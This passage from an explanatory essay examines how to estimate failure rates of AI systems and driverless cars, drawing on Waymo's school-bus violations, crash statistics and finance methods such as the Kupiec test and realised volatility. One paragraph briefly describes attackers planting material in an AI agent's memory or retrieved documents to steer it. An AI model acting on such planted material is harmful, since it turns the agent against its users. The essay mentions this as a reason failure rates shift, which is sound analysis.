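| Mid-September | Most Waymo cars have the new release | |
| 22 September | First known case of the fault | |
| 5–17 November | Waymo installs a fix in all 3,067 cars | 19 |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall | |
| 23 January 2026 | Federal accident investigators open a case | 23 |

The release is dated one day after the start of term. Cars rarely encounter stopped school buses in the summer holidays, so weekly violations would probably have risen in late August even if the software had never changed. Dividing violations by the number of stopped buses the cars encountered would separate the effect of the season from that of the fault. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) asked Waymo for that figure in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). Without it, the best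 option is to count violations by school week.

On 20 November the Austin school district (Austin ISD) complained that Waymo's software updates were "clearly not working as intended". Its *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) cited five violations since 5 November, when Waymo had told the district that updates were in place. These violations were weak evidence that the fix had failed, because some or all of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The last of the 19 violations was on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, and Waymo did not finish installing the fix until the 17th.

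Later violations are harder to dismiss. A district official told School Transportation News that the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test in early December, and that two or three more violations followed (*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). The total had reached 23 when the federal investigators opened their case, according to Education Week (2026).

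The violation rate probably fell after the fix, but a single extra violation would weaken the evidence considerably. The first 19 violations took about 13 school weeks, or 1.5 a week. The next four took about six and a half, excluding three weeks of holidays, or 0.6 a week. If the rate had stayed the same, each of the 23 violations would have had about a one-in-three chance of falling in the later period, and four or fewer would have done so about 7% of the time. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* gives a total of 24. If that is right, the later period had five violations, and the chance of five or fewer is 13%.

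Waymo linked 12 citations to the recalled fault. If all 12 were in Austin, the other seven violations there had some other cause, and they occurred at about 0.55 a school week. That is very close to the rate after the fix. On this reading the repair did what Waymo designed it to do, and the violations with other causes continued as before. (Some of the 12 may have been in Atlanta, which also recorded violations. The remainder in Austin would then be larger.)

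At least one later violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On 12 January a Waymo car stopped for a bus, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

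In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it knew of had occurred after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). This could be true even if the fix reduced the failure rate, because the period after it was much longer. If NHTSA's count ran from the start of the 2025 school year until the inquiry opened, it would cover about 13 school weeks before the fix and 35 after it. At a constant rate, 73% of incidents would come after the fix. Even if the rate had fallen by 60%, slightly more than half would come after it. Growth in Waymo's service would raise that share further.

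NHTSA is keeping the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out, so outsiders can't calculate the rate. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, but about a third of that time was summer holiday.

### Repairs and the Lucas critique

The estimate for Austin took the old rate, subtracted the violations that the repair should prevent, and left everything else unchanged. The economist Robert Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976) is the classic objection to this kind of reasoning. Economists at the time used relations estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies. For example, they might find that unemployment had been lower when inflation was higher, and conclude that a government could reduce unemployment by raising inflation. Lucas argued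 that such a relation depends on people's expectations, which in turn depend on the policy. Once workers and firms expect higher inflation, they build it into wages and prices, and the old relation no longer holds.

A repair is a change of policy in this sense. Pan and colleagues count any change to a system's software or operating policy as a repair. A repair is meant to lower one $p_j$ in the formula for the recorded rate. According to the Lucas critique, the other terms may change too, because they depended on how the operator was running the system. There is no sign that they did in Austin, though four violations are too few to rule it out.

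After the San Francisco power cut, Waymo began giving its cars more information about outages so that they could cross dark signals "more decisively". But the 7,000 successful crossings took place under the old policy, in which the software could request help from a person when it was uncertain. That record is good evidence about cars with human help, but much weaker evidence about how often a car will misjudge a junction in the next outage, when it will request help less often under the new policy.

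People who use a system can respond to a repair in the way Lucas described. Suppose the hospital's model made 33 serious errors in a year, of which doctors caught 30 and missed 3. A new version halves the errors to about 17, but doctors who rarely find a mistake may read less carefully and catch only 12. Logged errors would then fall from 30 to 12, while errors that reach patients would rise from 3 to 5. The figures are invented, but this result requires only a moderate loss of vigilance, with doctors catching 71% of errors instead of 91%.

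Attackers also respond, and they do so deliberately. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers plant material in an AI agent's memory, or in the documents it consults, and the material later influences what the agent does. An attacker who finds a working method can keep using it until the operator blocks it, then look for another. The failure rate just after a block may therefore be a poor forecast of the rate a few months later.

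The failure rate can also change without anyone adapting, when removing an old failure or its workaround exposes another fault. In December 2024 Anthropic found that some of its servers occasionally dropped the most probable next token (a word or part of a word) when the model was generating text. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they rewrote the code, believed they had removed the root cause, and took the workaround out. The workaround had been masking a deeper bug in a fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. While the workaround was in place, the log could hardly contain these failures, so no analysis of it would have predicted them.

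Other repairs reduce failures by reducing exposure. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that could drive its cars into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, until Waymo had a full remedy, it updated its maps and tightened the limits on the weather in which the cars could operate. According to another NHTSA recall notice, Waymo temporarily restricted freeway driving because of a separate fault that could lead cars into closed construction zones on freeways. Both measures lower a $w_j$ but may leave the corresponding $p_j$ unchanged. They can be sensible protection, but a few months without a flooded car would be poor evidence that the cars had become better at avoiding floods. If an operator lifts the restriction before the software has improved, some of the old failures are likely to return.

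### Changes in counting

The recorded failure rate can also change while the true rate stays the same. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 exempted a driverless car's crash if the property damage was likely to be under $1,000 and nothing else about the crash made it reportable. If a fifth of a company's reported crashes had been of this kind, its reported rate would have dropped by a fifth that summer, even with its cars driving exactly as before. In a log, that sudden drop would look the same as the effect of a successful software update.

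A change in who is looking for failures can have a larger effect on the recorded rate. Austin's school bus drivers had reported no problem with Waymo's cars. The district found the violations only when an incident in Atlanta prompted it to review video from its bus cameras, as its assistant police chief explained in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. A log based on drivers' reports would have contained no violations. Because the video was dated, the district could assign each violation to the day it happened. If the district had started recording only in October, the problem would have appeared to begin then.

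Even with video, the number of recorded violations depends on several decisions. Software on the bus cameras flags possible violations, the camera company's staff discard those they think are not offences, and the district's police decide which of the rest deserve a citation. Stricter screening at any stage would lower the recorded rate. NHTSA's definition is broader in one respect because it includes cars that passed a bus that was only beginning to extend its stop arm. NHTSA also told Waymo to count two reports of one incident separately. This is reasonable for an investigator who wants every document, but adding up the reports would overestimate the number of failures.

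An operator who has to change a reporting rule can estimate how the change affects the failure count by applying both the old and new rules for a few months. If the operator counts 50 failures under the old rule and 40 under the new one, dividing later counts by 0.8 makes them roughly comparable with earlier ones. The correction is an estimate from small numbers, and it works only while the mix of minor and serious failures stays about the same.

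## Which parts of the volatility method carry over to counts of AI failures?

An operator who counts failures consistently may still record too few to know how often the system fails now. A failure rate behaves much more like a share index's average return than like its volatility. Econometricians can estimate the volatility from a month of daily prices, or from one day of five-minute prices, but the same prices are almost useless for estimating the average return.

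### Average returns and volatility

Merton (1980), in *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, works out the difference in an appendix. Suppose the logarithm of a share index grows by $\mu$ a year on average, with variance $\sigma^2$ a year, and both stay constant for $h$ years. An analyst divides the $h$ years into $n$ equal intervals with returns $X_1, \dots, X_n$, and estimates

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^n X_k, \qquad \hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{h}\sum_{k=1}^n X_k^2 .$$

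The variances of these two estimates are

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma^2}{h}, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\hat\sigma^2) \approx \frac{2\sigma^4}{n}.$$

The number of intervals $n$ appears only in the second. Each return is the difference between two log prices, so when the returns are added up, every price cancels except the first and last. Recording every trade therefore gives the same $\hat\mu$ as knowing just those two prices. Squared returns don't cancel, and each one is a separate, very noisy measurement of the variance, so more of them give a better average. The estimate $\hat\sigma^2$ doesn't subtract the mean because this hardly matters over short intervals. With a mean return of 10% and a true variance of 0.04, daily data give 0.04003 on average.

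Merton's data cover the New York Stock Exchange from July 1926 to June 1978. Shares returned an average of 0.655% a month more than Treasury bills, with a standard deviation of 5.88%. Over 624 months, the standard error of that average is 0.24%, so a 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 1.1% a month. Daily prices for the same 52 years would not narrow that interval. But if the variance were constant, daily prices would reduce the standard error of its estimate to about 1% of the variance, compared with about 20% for annual prices.

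Prices can be sampled only so finely, because the last recorded price of a share may be hours old. Merton estimated that squared daily changes in the index captured only about 59% of its variance because of these stale prices, and he corrected for this.

The estimate of the average return improves only with a longer history, and Avdis and Wachter (2013) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Equity Premium* that a longer history may be less relevant to the present. In their data for 1953 to 2011, shares returned an average of 0.43% a month more than Treasury bills. In simulations of histories that long, this average had a standard error of 0.089 percentage points, about a fifth of the average itself.

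### Short windows

The variance wasn't constant. Merton estimated it for thirteen successive four-year periods, each running from July to June. Five of these estimates show the range.

| Period | Average monthly variance | Standard deviation per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1926–30 | 0.00372 | 6.1% |
| 1930–34 | 0.01743 | 13.2% |
| 1942–46 | 0.00179 | 4.2% |
| 1962–66 | 0.00106 | 3.2% |
| 1974–78 | 0.00251 | 5.0% |
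| All 52 years | 0.00347 | 5.9% |

The variance in 1930–34 was more than sixteen times that in 1962–66. The average variance for all 52 years is higher than the variance in any of the nine four-year periods after 1942, so an investor in 1978 who relied on that average would have overestimated the risk in every one of those periods.

Because finer sampling makes up for a shorter span, econometricians can avoid much of this problem by measuring each day's volatility separately. They add up the squared returns within the day to get the realised variance, whose square root is the realised volatility. *Modeling and Forecasting Realized Volatility* (Andersen, Bollerslev and colleagues, 2003) supplies the theory, which allows volatility to change during the day. An American trading day of six and a half hours contains 78 five-minute returns. If volatility is steady that day, the standard error of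 the realised variance is $\sqrt{2/78}$, or 16%, of its value, compared with 141% for a single daily return.

Bollerslev and Andersen (2006), in *Realized Return Volatility, Asset Pricing, and Risk Management*, report that in realistic cases a perfect model's next-day forecast would explain up to half of the variation in realised volatility, but only about 5% of the variation in squared daily returns. Five minutes is a good interval for measuring realised volatility. Liu, Patton and Sheppard, in *Does anything beat 5-minute RV?*, compared the five-minute estimator with more than 400 others on 31 assets and found little evidence that any did better.

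Measuring yesterday's volatility this way requires almost no assumption of stationarity, but forecasting tomorrow's requires a model, such as GARCH, of how each day's volatility depends on the previous day's.

### The number of failures is the sample size

Now suppose that failures follow a Poisson process with rate $\lambda$ over an exposure $T$, so that the number of failures $N$ has mean and variance $\lambda T$. The estimated rate is $N/T$, so its variance is

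$$\mathrm{Var}\!\left(\frac{N}{T}\right) = \frac{\lambda T}{T^2} = \frac{\lambda}{T}.$$

This has the same form as Merton's $\sigma^2/h$, for a similar reason. However many slices the operator cuts the log into, the counts add up to $N$. Squaring the counts doesn't help either. Once the slices are so short that none contains more than one failure, every count is 0 or 1, so the squared counts also add up to $N$. The exact failure times can help show whether the rate changed, but if it was constant, they don't improve the estimate.

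Dividing the standard deviation of the estimate by $\lambda$ gives its relative error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\lambda/T}}{\lambda} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda T}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}}.$$

With 100 failures the error is about 10%. With 30, the hospital's total for the year, it is 18%, and with 3 it is 58%. At 3 the formula is only a rough guide, and the exact 95% interval runs from 0.62 to 8.77 failures, a fourteenfold range. More exposure improves the estimate only by producing more failures. A crash rate estimated from three crashes in ten million miles is no more precise, in relative terms, than an error rate estimated from three errors in a thousand drafts.

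This holds only while the rate is constant, so the effective sample size is the number of failures within one regime. If the hospital's error rate doubled at midyear, as in the earlier example, only the 20 errors after the change are direct evidence about next month's rate, and the estimate has a relative standard error of 22%.

Cruise's cars are a more extreme case. They had 154 disengagements in two years, enough to estimate a constant rate with an error of 8%, but the rate fell by 7% a month. If the cars drove the same distance every month, only about eight of the 154 happened in the last three months, and a rate based on those eight has an error of 35%. Fitting a trend like the one Pan and colleagues used lets the estimate include the other 146, provided the rate followed that trend.

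Clustered failures reduce the effective sample size further. Pony AI's monthly counts had about three times the Poisson variance, so its 43 disengagements give about as much information as 14 independent ones, and the error in the estimated rate is 26% instead of 15%.

Related data can sometimes make an estimate more precise. In simulations, Avdis and Wachter cut the error in the estimated equity premium from 0.089% to 0.050% a month by using dividends relative to prices as well as returns. For an AI system, the related data might be minor errors, which are more frequent than serious ones. This works only if the two rates move together, which they would stop doing if a repair fixed only the minor errors.

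### Systems with very heavy use

However, some AI systems get more use in a day than a hospital's model gets in a century. A service that handles 10 million requests a day and fails once per 1,000 requests produces 10,000 failures a day, enough to estimate the daily rate with an error of 1% and the hourly rate with an error of about 5%. Its operator could follow this rate almost as closely as traders follow volatility, and would clearly see within an hour if a release had raised it by half.

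This argument is good for common failures but quickly weakens for rarer ones. The same service needs about 14 minutes to produce 100 failures of a kind that occurs once per 1,000 requests. It needs ten days if the rate is one per million, and nearly three years if it is one per 100 million. A model that the operator replaced after 16 days would have produced one or two failures of the rarest kind.

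The figures also assume that the operator notices every failure. Software can detect a crash or a timeout, but someone has to read a discharge summary to find out that it is wrong. If reviewers check 2,000 of the 10 million daily outputs, the useful exposure is 2,000 a day. At one failure per 1,000, they find two a day and take fifty days to find 100. Medical outcomes are also often censored, as Chakraborty notes, meaning that nobody learns what happened to some of the patients.

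Heavy use on one day also can't show how much the failure rate varies between days, and realised volatility has the same limitation. All of Tuesday's requests go to much the same models and servers, so ten million of them measure Tuesday's rate very precisely but provide only one observation of the daily rate.

### Losses beyond a bank's limit

Banks also count rare bad events, and these counts resemble counts of AI failures more closely than returns do. A bank's value-at-risk, or VaR, is a loss that its trading should exceed on only a small, stated share of days, often 1%. Days with larger losses are called exceptions. Over about 250 trading days, a bank whose 1% VaR estimates are accurate should have two or three exceptions.

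The Swiss bank UBS had 29 in 2007, according to Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*. The standard way to judge such a count is the Kupiec test. Let $q$ be the stated share of exceptions, $n_1$ the number of exceptions, $n_0$ the number of other days, and $\hat q = n_1/(n_0+n_1)$ the share observed. The test compares how probable the record is under $q$ and under $\hat q$:

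$$LR = -2\log\frac{(1-q)^{n_0}\,q^{n_1}}{(1-\hat q)^{n_0}\,\hat q^{\,n_1}}.$$

If the stated share is right and the days are independent, $LR$ exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time in long records. For UBS in 2007, $LR$ is about 92.

Most cases are less clear. Over 250 days, a bank passes the test with anywhere from one to six exceptions. If its true exception rate is 2% instead of 1%, it will still pass about three times in four. The test is weak here because it relies on so few exceptions, just as a rate based on three failures is imprecise.

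A longer record increases the expected count but may combine different regimes. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, a 2007 news report, reports that UBS had 16 exceptions in the third quarter, its first since 1998. UBS had 29 exceptions in the nine years from 1999 to 2007, compared with an expected 22 or 23. The test statistic for the nine years is 1.7, so UBS passes, because its limits were too high for eight years and far too low for about six months, and the two errors roughly cancel.

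Peter Christoffersen's 1998 test checks whether exceptions cluster. It uses $q_{01}$, the chance of an exception after a normal day, and $q_{11}$, the chance of an exception after a day that had one. If exceptions are independent, the two are equal. The test compares the best fit with $q_{01}=q_{11}$ to the best fit without that restriction, again with a threshold of 3.84.

Suppose a bank has five exceptions in 500 days, the expected number. If they fall on five consecutive days, the Christoffersen statistic is about 37. If they fall on alternate days within a nine-day span, the statistic is 0.1 and the bank passes, because no exception directly follows another. Christoffersen and Denis Pelletier later devised a test based on the number of days between exceptions, which avoids this problem.

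O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, applied such tests to the 1% limits of five large US banks, from the early 2000s through the financial crisis. Over the whole period, four of the five had exception rates that did not differ significantly from 1%. But the tests strongly rejected independence at every bank, because nearly all the exceptions came after May 2007. The banks exceeded their limits on at most 0.4% of days before then and on 2.7% to 10% of days during the crisis.

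At the bank with the 10% rate, exceptions during the crisis were about ten times as frequent as they should have been, but neither test found clustering among them. So when a test rejects independence over a long record, the reason may be a change in the rate rather than one bad day leading to another.

The banks' limits adjusted slowly because they relied on windows of past market data that averaged about three years, and in 2007 those windows contained mostly quiet days. O'Brien and Szerszen also calculated limits with a GARCH model of each bank's own daily trading results. These limits responded faster, and the exceedances clustered at only one bank. Losses exceeded them on 2.4% to 3.4% of crisis days, which is better than the banks' own limits but still well above 1%.

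Faster updating does not always help. Exceptions rose again when Covid disrupted markets in early 2020, and the Federal Reserve (2021) found that other standard VaR models would have had about as many. In the spring of 2025, after new US tariffs, exceptions rose to their highest level since 2021, according to Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty after banks lose $631m*.

The Kupiec test carries over to AI failures with no real change. Suppose a vendor had promised the hospital at most one serious error per 1,000 drafts. That would mean at most 12 expected errors in the year's 12,000 drafts, but doctors found 30. The test statistic is about 19, so the promise was almost certainly wrong for that hospital. The test needs a rate stated beforehand. Banks have to state one every day, and an AI operator could record an expected failure rate at each release.

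The Christoffersen test needs more adaptation. With one error per 400 drafts, two consecutive drafts are almost never both wrong, so the hospital would have to compare days or weeks. The hospital also has far fewer periods to compare than a bank. If it set a limit of six serious errors a month, errors occurring at a constant rate of 2.5 a month would exceed that limit about once in six years, so checking the limit would take decades.

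### Severity and regret

Chakraborty argues that hospitals should go further and monitor medical AI with risk measures from finance, because most harm to patients comes from a few severe errors and from small ones that build up, and average accuracy hides both. Banks learned to look beyond averages because a few days can account for most of a year's losses.

The main proposal is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. In Chakraborty's simulated year of drift, CVaR rose from 0.08 to 0.28 and crossed the safety threshold by month six. An alarm on CVaR would have detected the problem, which did not show in the AUC, though calibration error also crossed its own threshold by that month.

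CVaR is useful only if reviewers grade failures by severity. The hospital's log records only whether each draft was seriously wrong. CVaR at the 5% level is the average loss among the worst 600 of the 12,000 drafts. Those 600 include all 30 errors, so the average is 30/600, or 5%, which is the failure rate multiplied by 20. If reviewers also scored the harm from each error, CVaR could rise because errors became more harmful, even if their number stayed the same.

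But an average over the worst cases is based on few cases, and it is least reliable when it matters most. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated this average, called expected shortfall, for the five banks. On crisis days when losses passed the GARCH-based limit, the actual average loss exceeded the estimate at every bank, by amounts ranging from a fifth at the best bank to more than four fifths at the worst. An operator with a dozen serious failures would get a less accurate estimate than these banks, which had a profit or loss for every trading day.

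Exception counts have also been a poor warning of disaster. *Exceptions to the rule*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, concludes from the financial crisis that they cannot predict which banks will fail, although regulators had hoped they would reveal weak risk models early. A bank can fail because its lenders withdraw their funding, which a count of bad trading days doesn't measure. Similarly, a steady rate of small errors in an AI system is weak evidence about a kind of failure that has not yet occurred.

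Chakraborty's other import is regret, the total difference between the losses from the decisions made and the losses from the best decisions in hindsight:

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\ell(a_t) - \ell(a_t^*)\right],$$

where $a_t$ is the action taken at time $t$, $a_t^*$ is the best action in hindsight and $\ell$ is the loss. The example is a system that keeps recommending observation for slow-growing cancers. Each recommendation may be defensible, but together they delay treatment for the patients whose disease progresses. Regret describes this harm well, but is much harder to calculate in medicine than in finance. An investor can look up the price of a share they didn't buy, whereas nobody observes how a patient would have fared under the other treatment. A hospital would need a trial or a causal model to estimate it.

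| Part of the method | Does it carry over to AI failures? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a stated rate against a count (Kupiec) | Yes | Needs a rate stated beforehand; a pass means little if the expected count is small |
| Testing for clusters (Christoffersen) | Conditionally | Needs many days or weeks, several of them with failures |
| Short windows, as in realised volatility | Conditionally | An error of 10% takes about 100 recorded failures per window |
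| GARCH-style updating from recent data | Conditionally | Recent data must contain enough failures to show a change |
| A longer history | Conditionally | The rate must have stayed constant, or followed a known trend |
| Average loss in the worst cases (CVaR) | Conditionally | Reviewers must grade severity, and there must be many graded failures |
| Regret | Conditionally | Someone must estimate what the other decision would have led to |
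| More precision from finer sampling | No | Cutting the log into smaller slices adds no failures |

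## How does an average failure rate hide a change?

A longer log usually gives a narrower confidence interval, even if the failure rate changed over the period it covers. The interval then narrows around an average of past rates, which may be far from the current rate.

### An average weighted by use

Divide the log into periods short enough for the rate to be constant within each. Period $i$ has exposure $T_i$, rate $\lambda_i$ and $N_i$ failures, and the total exposure is $T$. The pooled rate and its expected value are

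$$\hat\lambda = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i N_i, \qquad E[\hat\lambda] = \sum_i \frac{T_i}{T}\,\lambda_i = \bar\lambda .$$

The pooled failure rate is an average of the rates in each past period, weighted by how much the system was used in that period. It doesn't depend on the order of the periods, so a system whose failure rate doubled at midyear can have the same pooled rate as one whose failure rate halved then.

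Independent Poisson counts with different rates still sum to a Poisson count, with mean $\bar\lambda T$. The exact interval for a Poisson mean is therefore still correct, but only for estimating the average rate $\bar\lambda$.

When the hospital's error rate doubled at midyear, from 1.7 to 3.3 per 1,000 drafts, the interval for the year still included the current rate, but only because an interval based on 30 errors is wide. A hospital ten times as large with the same two rates would log 300 errors in 120,000 drafts, and its interval would be 2.2 to 2.8 per 1,000, which excludes both rates.

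### Fast-growing use

Growth in use makes the pooled rate less stale. If use has always doubled every $D$ months, half of all exposure falls in the last $D$ months, and the pooled rate reflects a fraction $1-2^{-s/D}$ of a change made $s$ months ago. The average age of the exposure is $D/\ln 2$, or about $1.44D$. If the doubling time is eight months and the failure rate rises or falls in a straight line, the pooled rate equals the actual rate from about a year ago.

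Waymo's early record is a real case. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of crashes up to the end of 2024 and kept those that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. By their count, Waymo's driverless cars had 0.66 injury crashes per million miles in 2023 and 0.20 in 2024. About four fifths of the 50 million miles were in 2024, so the pooled rate is 0.28. With equal mileage in the two years it would have been 0.43. Growth removed most of the staleness, but the pooled rate was still 40% above the latest one. (Both yearly rates come from very few crashes, about six in 2023 and eight in 2024.)

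Waymo argues on its public safety page for pooling all its driverless miles, because recent miles outweigh old ones and splitting the record into smaller portions would reduce its statistical power. Both points are right. More than half of the 271.3 million miles it had driven by the end of June 2026 came after September 2025.

But the protection weakens as growth slows. The last quarter of 2025 accounted for 26% of all miles driven by then, while the second quarter of 2026 accounted for only 19%. If the injury rate had doubled on 1 April 2026, the pooled rate at the end of June would have been 19% higher.

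### Formatting errors and harmful answers

The total failure rate can also fall while the failures that matter most become more common. Suppose a language model makes 10 formatting errors and gives 0.1 harmful answers per 1,000 requests. After an update, it makes 5 formatting errors and gives 1 harmful answer.

| Per 1,000 requests | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting errors | 10 | 5 | −50% |
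| Harmful answers | 0.1 | 1 | +900% |
| All failures | 10.1 | 6 | −41% |

More data would not correct the impression of progress. With 10,000 requests before the update and 10,000 after it, the operator would expect failures to fall from 101 to 60, a drop too large to blame on chance. But harmful answers would rise from about 1 to about 10. If their rate had stayed constant, the probability that at least 10 of 11 harmful answers came after the update would be about 0.6%, so an operator who counted them separately would have good evidence of the problem.

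Whether the update made the system worse overall depends on how bad a harmful answer is compared with a formatting error. If a harmful answer is $w$ times as bad, the weighted total goes from $10 + 0.1w$ to $5 + w$, so it increases when $w$ is above about 5.6. Most people would put $w$ far higher.

Looking only at the mix of failures can make one type seem more frequent when only its share has grown. Harmful answers rise from 1% to 17% of failures in this example, but their share would also have risen, from 1% to 2%, if the update had only halved formatting errors. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for driverless and human-driven cars. The method doesn't use mileage, so it can cover companies that don't publish any, but without mileage it can't establish whether any type of crash became more frequent.

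### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo counts a crash as an injury crash if anyone involved reported an injury, whoever was at fault. It publishes the miles driven and the injury crash rate for each city. The number of crashes must be a whole number, so it can be worked out exactly from these figures even though the rate is rounded. In Los Angeles, for example, 58 crashes in 67.1 million miles give the published rate of 0.86 per million miles, whereas 57 would give 0.85 and 59 would give 0.88.

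| City | Million miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Implied injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 52 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 55 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 58 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 11 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 7 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 183 |

Dividing 183 by 271.3 gives the pooled rate of 0.67. Its 95% interval is 0.58 to 0.78, and of the five city rates, only San Francisco's falls inside. Atlanta's seven crashes could still easily come from a rate of 0.67, but the pooled rate describes Los Angeles and Phoenix poorly.

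It also depends on how Waymo divides its miles between cities. Outside Los Angeles, the cars had 125 injury crashes in 204.2 million miles, or 0.61 per million. If $s$ is the share of miles in Los Angeles, the overall rate is

$$0.61\,(1-s) + 0.86\,s .$$

$s$ is now about 25%. If it rose to 50% and the other cities shrank in proportion, the overall rate would rise from 0.67 to 0.74, an increase of about 9%, even though no city's crash rate had changed. If every city's rate also fell by 5%, the overall rate would still rise, to 0.70. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

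Waymo's driving is already shifting towards Los Angeles. The city accounted for 20% of the miles driven up to September 2025, but 32% of the miles Waymo added in its four older cities in the first half of 2026.

### Subtracting one snapshot from another

Waymo's published rates are cumulative, so calculating a recent rate means subtracting the miles and crashes in an older snapshot from those in a newer one. By the end of December 2025, Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles with 0.71 injury crashes per million. Multiplying miles by rates gives about 121 crashes through December and 182 through June. That leaves about 61 crashes in the 100.6 million miles between the snapshots, or 0.60 per million. Because the published rates are rounded, the recent rate could be between 0.58 and 0.62. Working back to whole numbers of crashes in each city puts the totals at 122 and 183.

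The December figures exclude Atlanta because it had too few miles, but the June figures include its whole history. Subtracting the December totals from the June totals would therefore assign Atlanta's 2025 crashes and miles to 2026. Comparing only the four cities in both snapshots is safer.

| City | Rate to December 2025 | Crashes, January–June 2026 | Million miles, January–June 2026 | Rate, January–June 2026 |
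|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 | 12 | 23.5 | 0.51 |
| San Francisco | 0.77 | 14 | 28.9 | 0.48 |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 | 24 | 29.2 | 0.82 |
| Austin | 0.65 | 4 | 10.3 | 0.39 |
| All four | 0.71 | 54 | 92.0 | 0.59 |

The published rate fell by only 6% between the snapshots, from 0.71 to 0.67, but the rate in the new miles was 18% below the earlier average. A shift in mileage toward Los Angeles also hid some of the improvement. At each city's earlier rate, the new miles would have produced about 69 crashes, but the actual number was 54, which is 22% lower.

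The drop from 0.71 to 0.59 is mild evidence that the cars were getting safer. The interval for the new rate runs from 0.44 to 0.77, which includes the old rate, and a gap this large would appear about one time in four even if nothing had changed.

Other outcomes moved in different directions. Crashes in which an airbag went off rose from 0.28 to 0.33 per million miles in the same four cities, a difference that chance could easily explain. Among injury crashes, those that Waymo classes as secondary, because they follow an earlier collision, numbered 11 in the first 170.7 million miles and 12 in the next 100.6 million, so their rate nearly doubled. Sideways collisions with other vehicles fell from 10 to 2. Each of these shifts could also be luck, and anyone who searches nine categories of crash will probably find one that seems to have changed. But they show how much individual categories can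 shift while the total stays fairly steady.

Revisions are harder to allow for, because subtracting one snapshot from another across a revision makes old crashes look new. According to its release notes, Waymo (2025) began counting injuries of unknown severity in October 2024. This change, a corrected report, and a case in which a riderless minibike tumbled into a Waymo car's lane added six older crashes to the injury total. If six of the 54 crashes were reclassified crashes from before 2026, the rate for the new miles would be 0.52 instead of 0.59.

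Late reports have a similar effect. People may report an injury months after a crash, so the most recent months tend to look too safe. The subtraction partly corrects for this, because injuries from late 2025 that people reported in 2026 fall in the newer period. This correction is rough when mileage is growing.

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reviewed the company's figures to the end of March 2026 and emphasised how consistent they were, even though its operating environment had "changed substantially". Its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, the same reduction as in the total to the end of December. But 77% of the miles in the March total were also in the December total. If the injury rate had doubled in the first quarter of 2026, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only to about 78%.

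Subtraction gives better support for Waymo's claim. Applied to the city figures Waymo published for March, it shows that the four older cities had 29 injury crashes in 44.5 million new miles. That is 0.65 per million, a little below the earlier average.

### The first seven million miles

*Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, reported 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023. The June 2026 figure of 0.67 is more than 60% higher, which makes it appear that Waymo's cars have become more dangerous.

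Most of that increase disappears on inspection. A rate of 0.41 per million miles over 7.14 million miles is about three crashes. In October 2024 Kusano and colleagues revised the rate to 0.6, or about four crashes, probably because Waymo widened its definition of an injury crash, which it did on the day the revision came out. A difference of about one crash raised the rate by over a third and cut the estimated reduction relative to human drivers from 85% to 80%. With four crashes, the 95% interval runs from 0.15 to 1.43 per million miles, so the early record is compatible with a rate anywhere from a quarter of today's to twice today's.

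The choice of definition can matter even more. Up to December 2024, Waymo counted 36 injury crashes in 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco, or 0.82 per million miles, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*. Teoh and colleagues found a rate of 0.28 for a very similar set of miles. They left out crashes too minor for a reasonable person to report, such as those where someone complained of pain but left the scene. Both definitions are defensible, but comparing a rate under one with a rate under the other would show a threefold change that never happened.

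The mix of cities also differed. Los Angeles supplied at most 2% of the first 7.14 million miles, and the rest came from Phoenix and San Francisco. At the rates those two cities had in June 2026, the early pooled rate would have been between 0.56 and 0.67. The revised figure is at the bottom of that range, so the early record isn't good evidence that the cars have got worse.

### What the adjusted benchmarks correct

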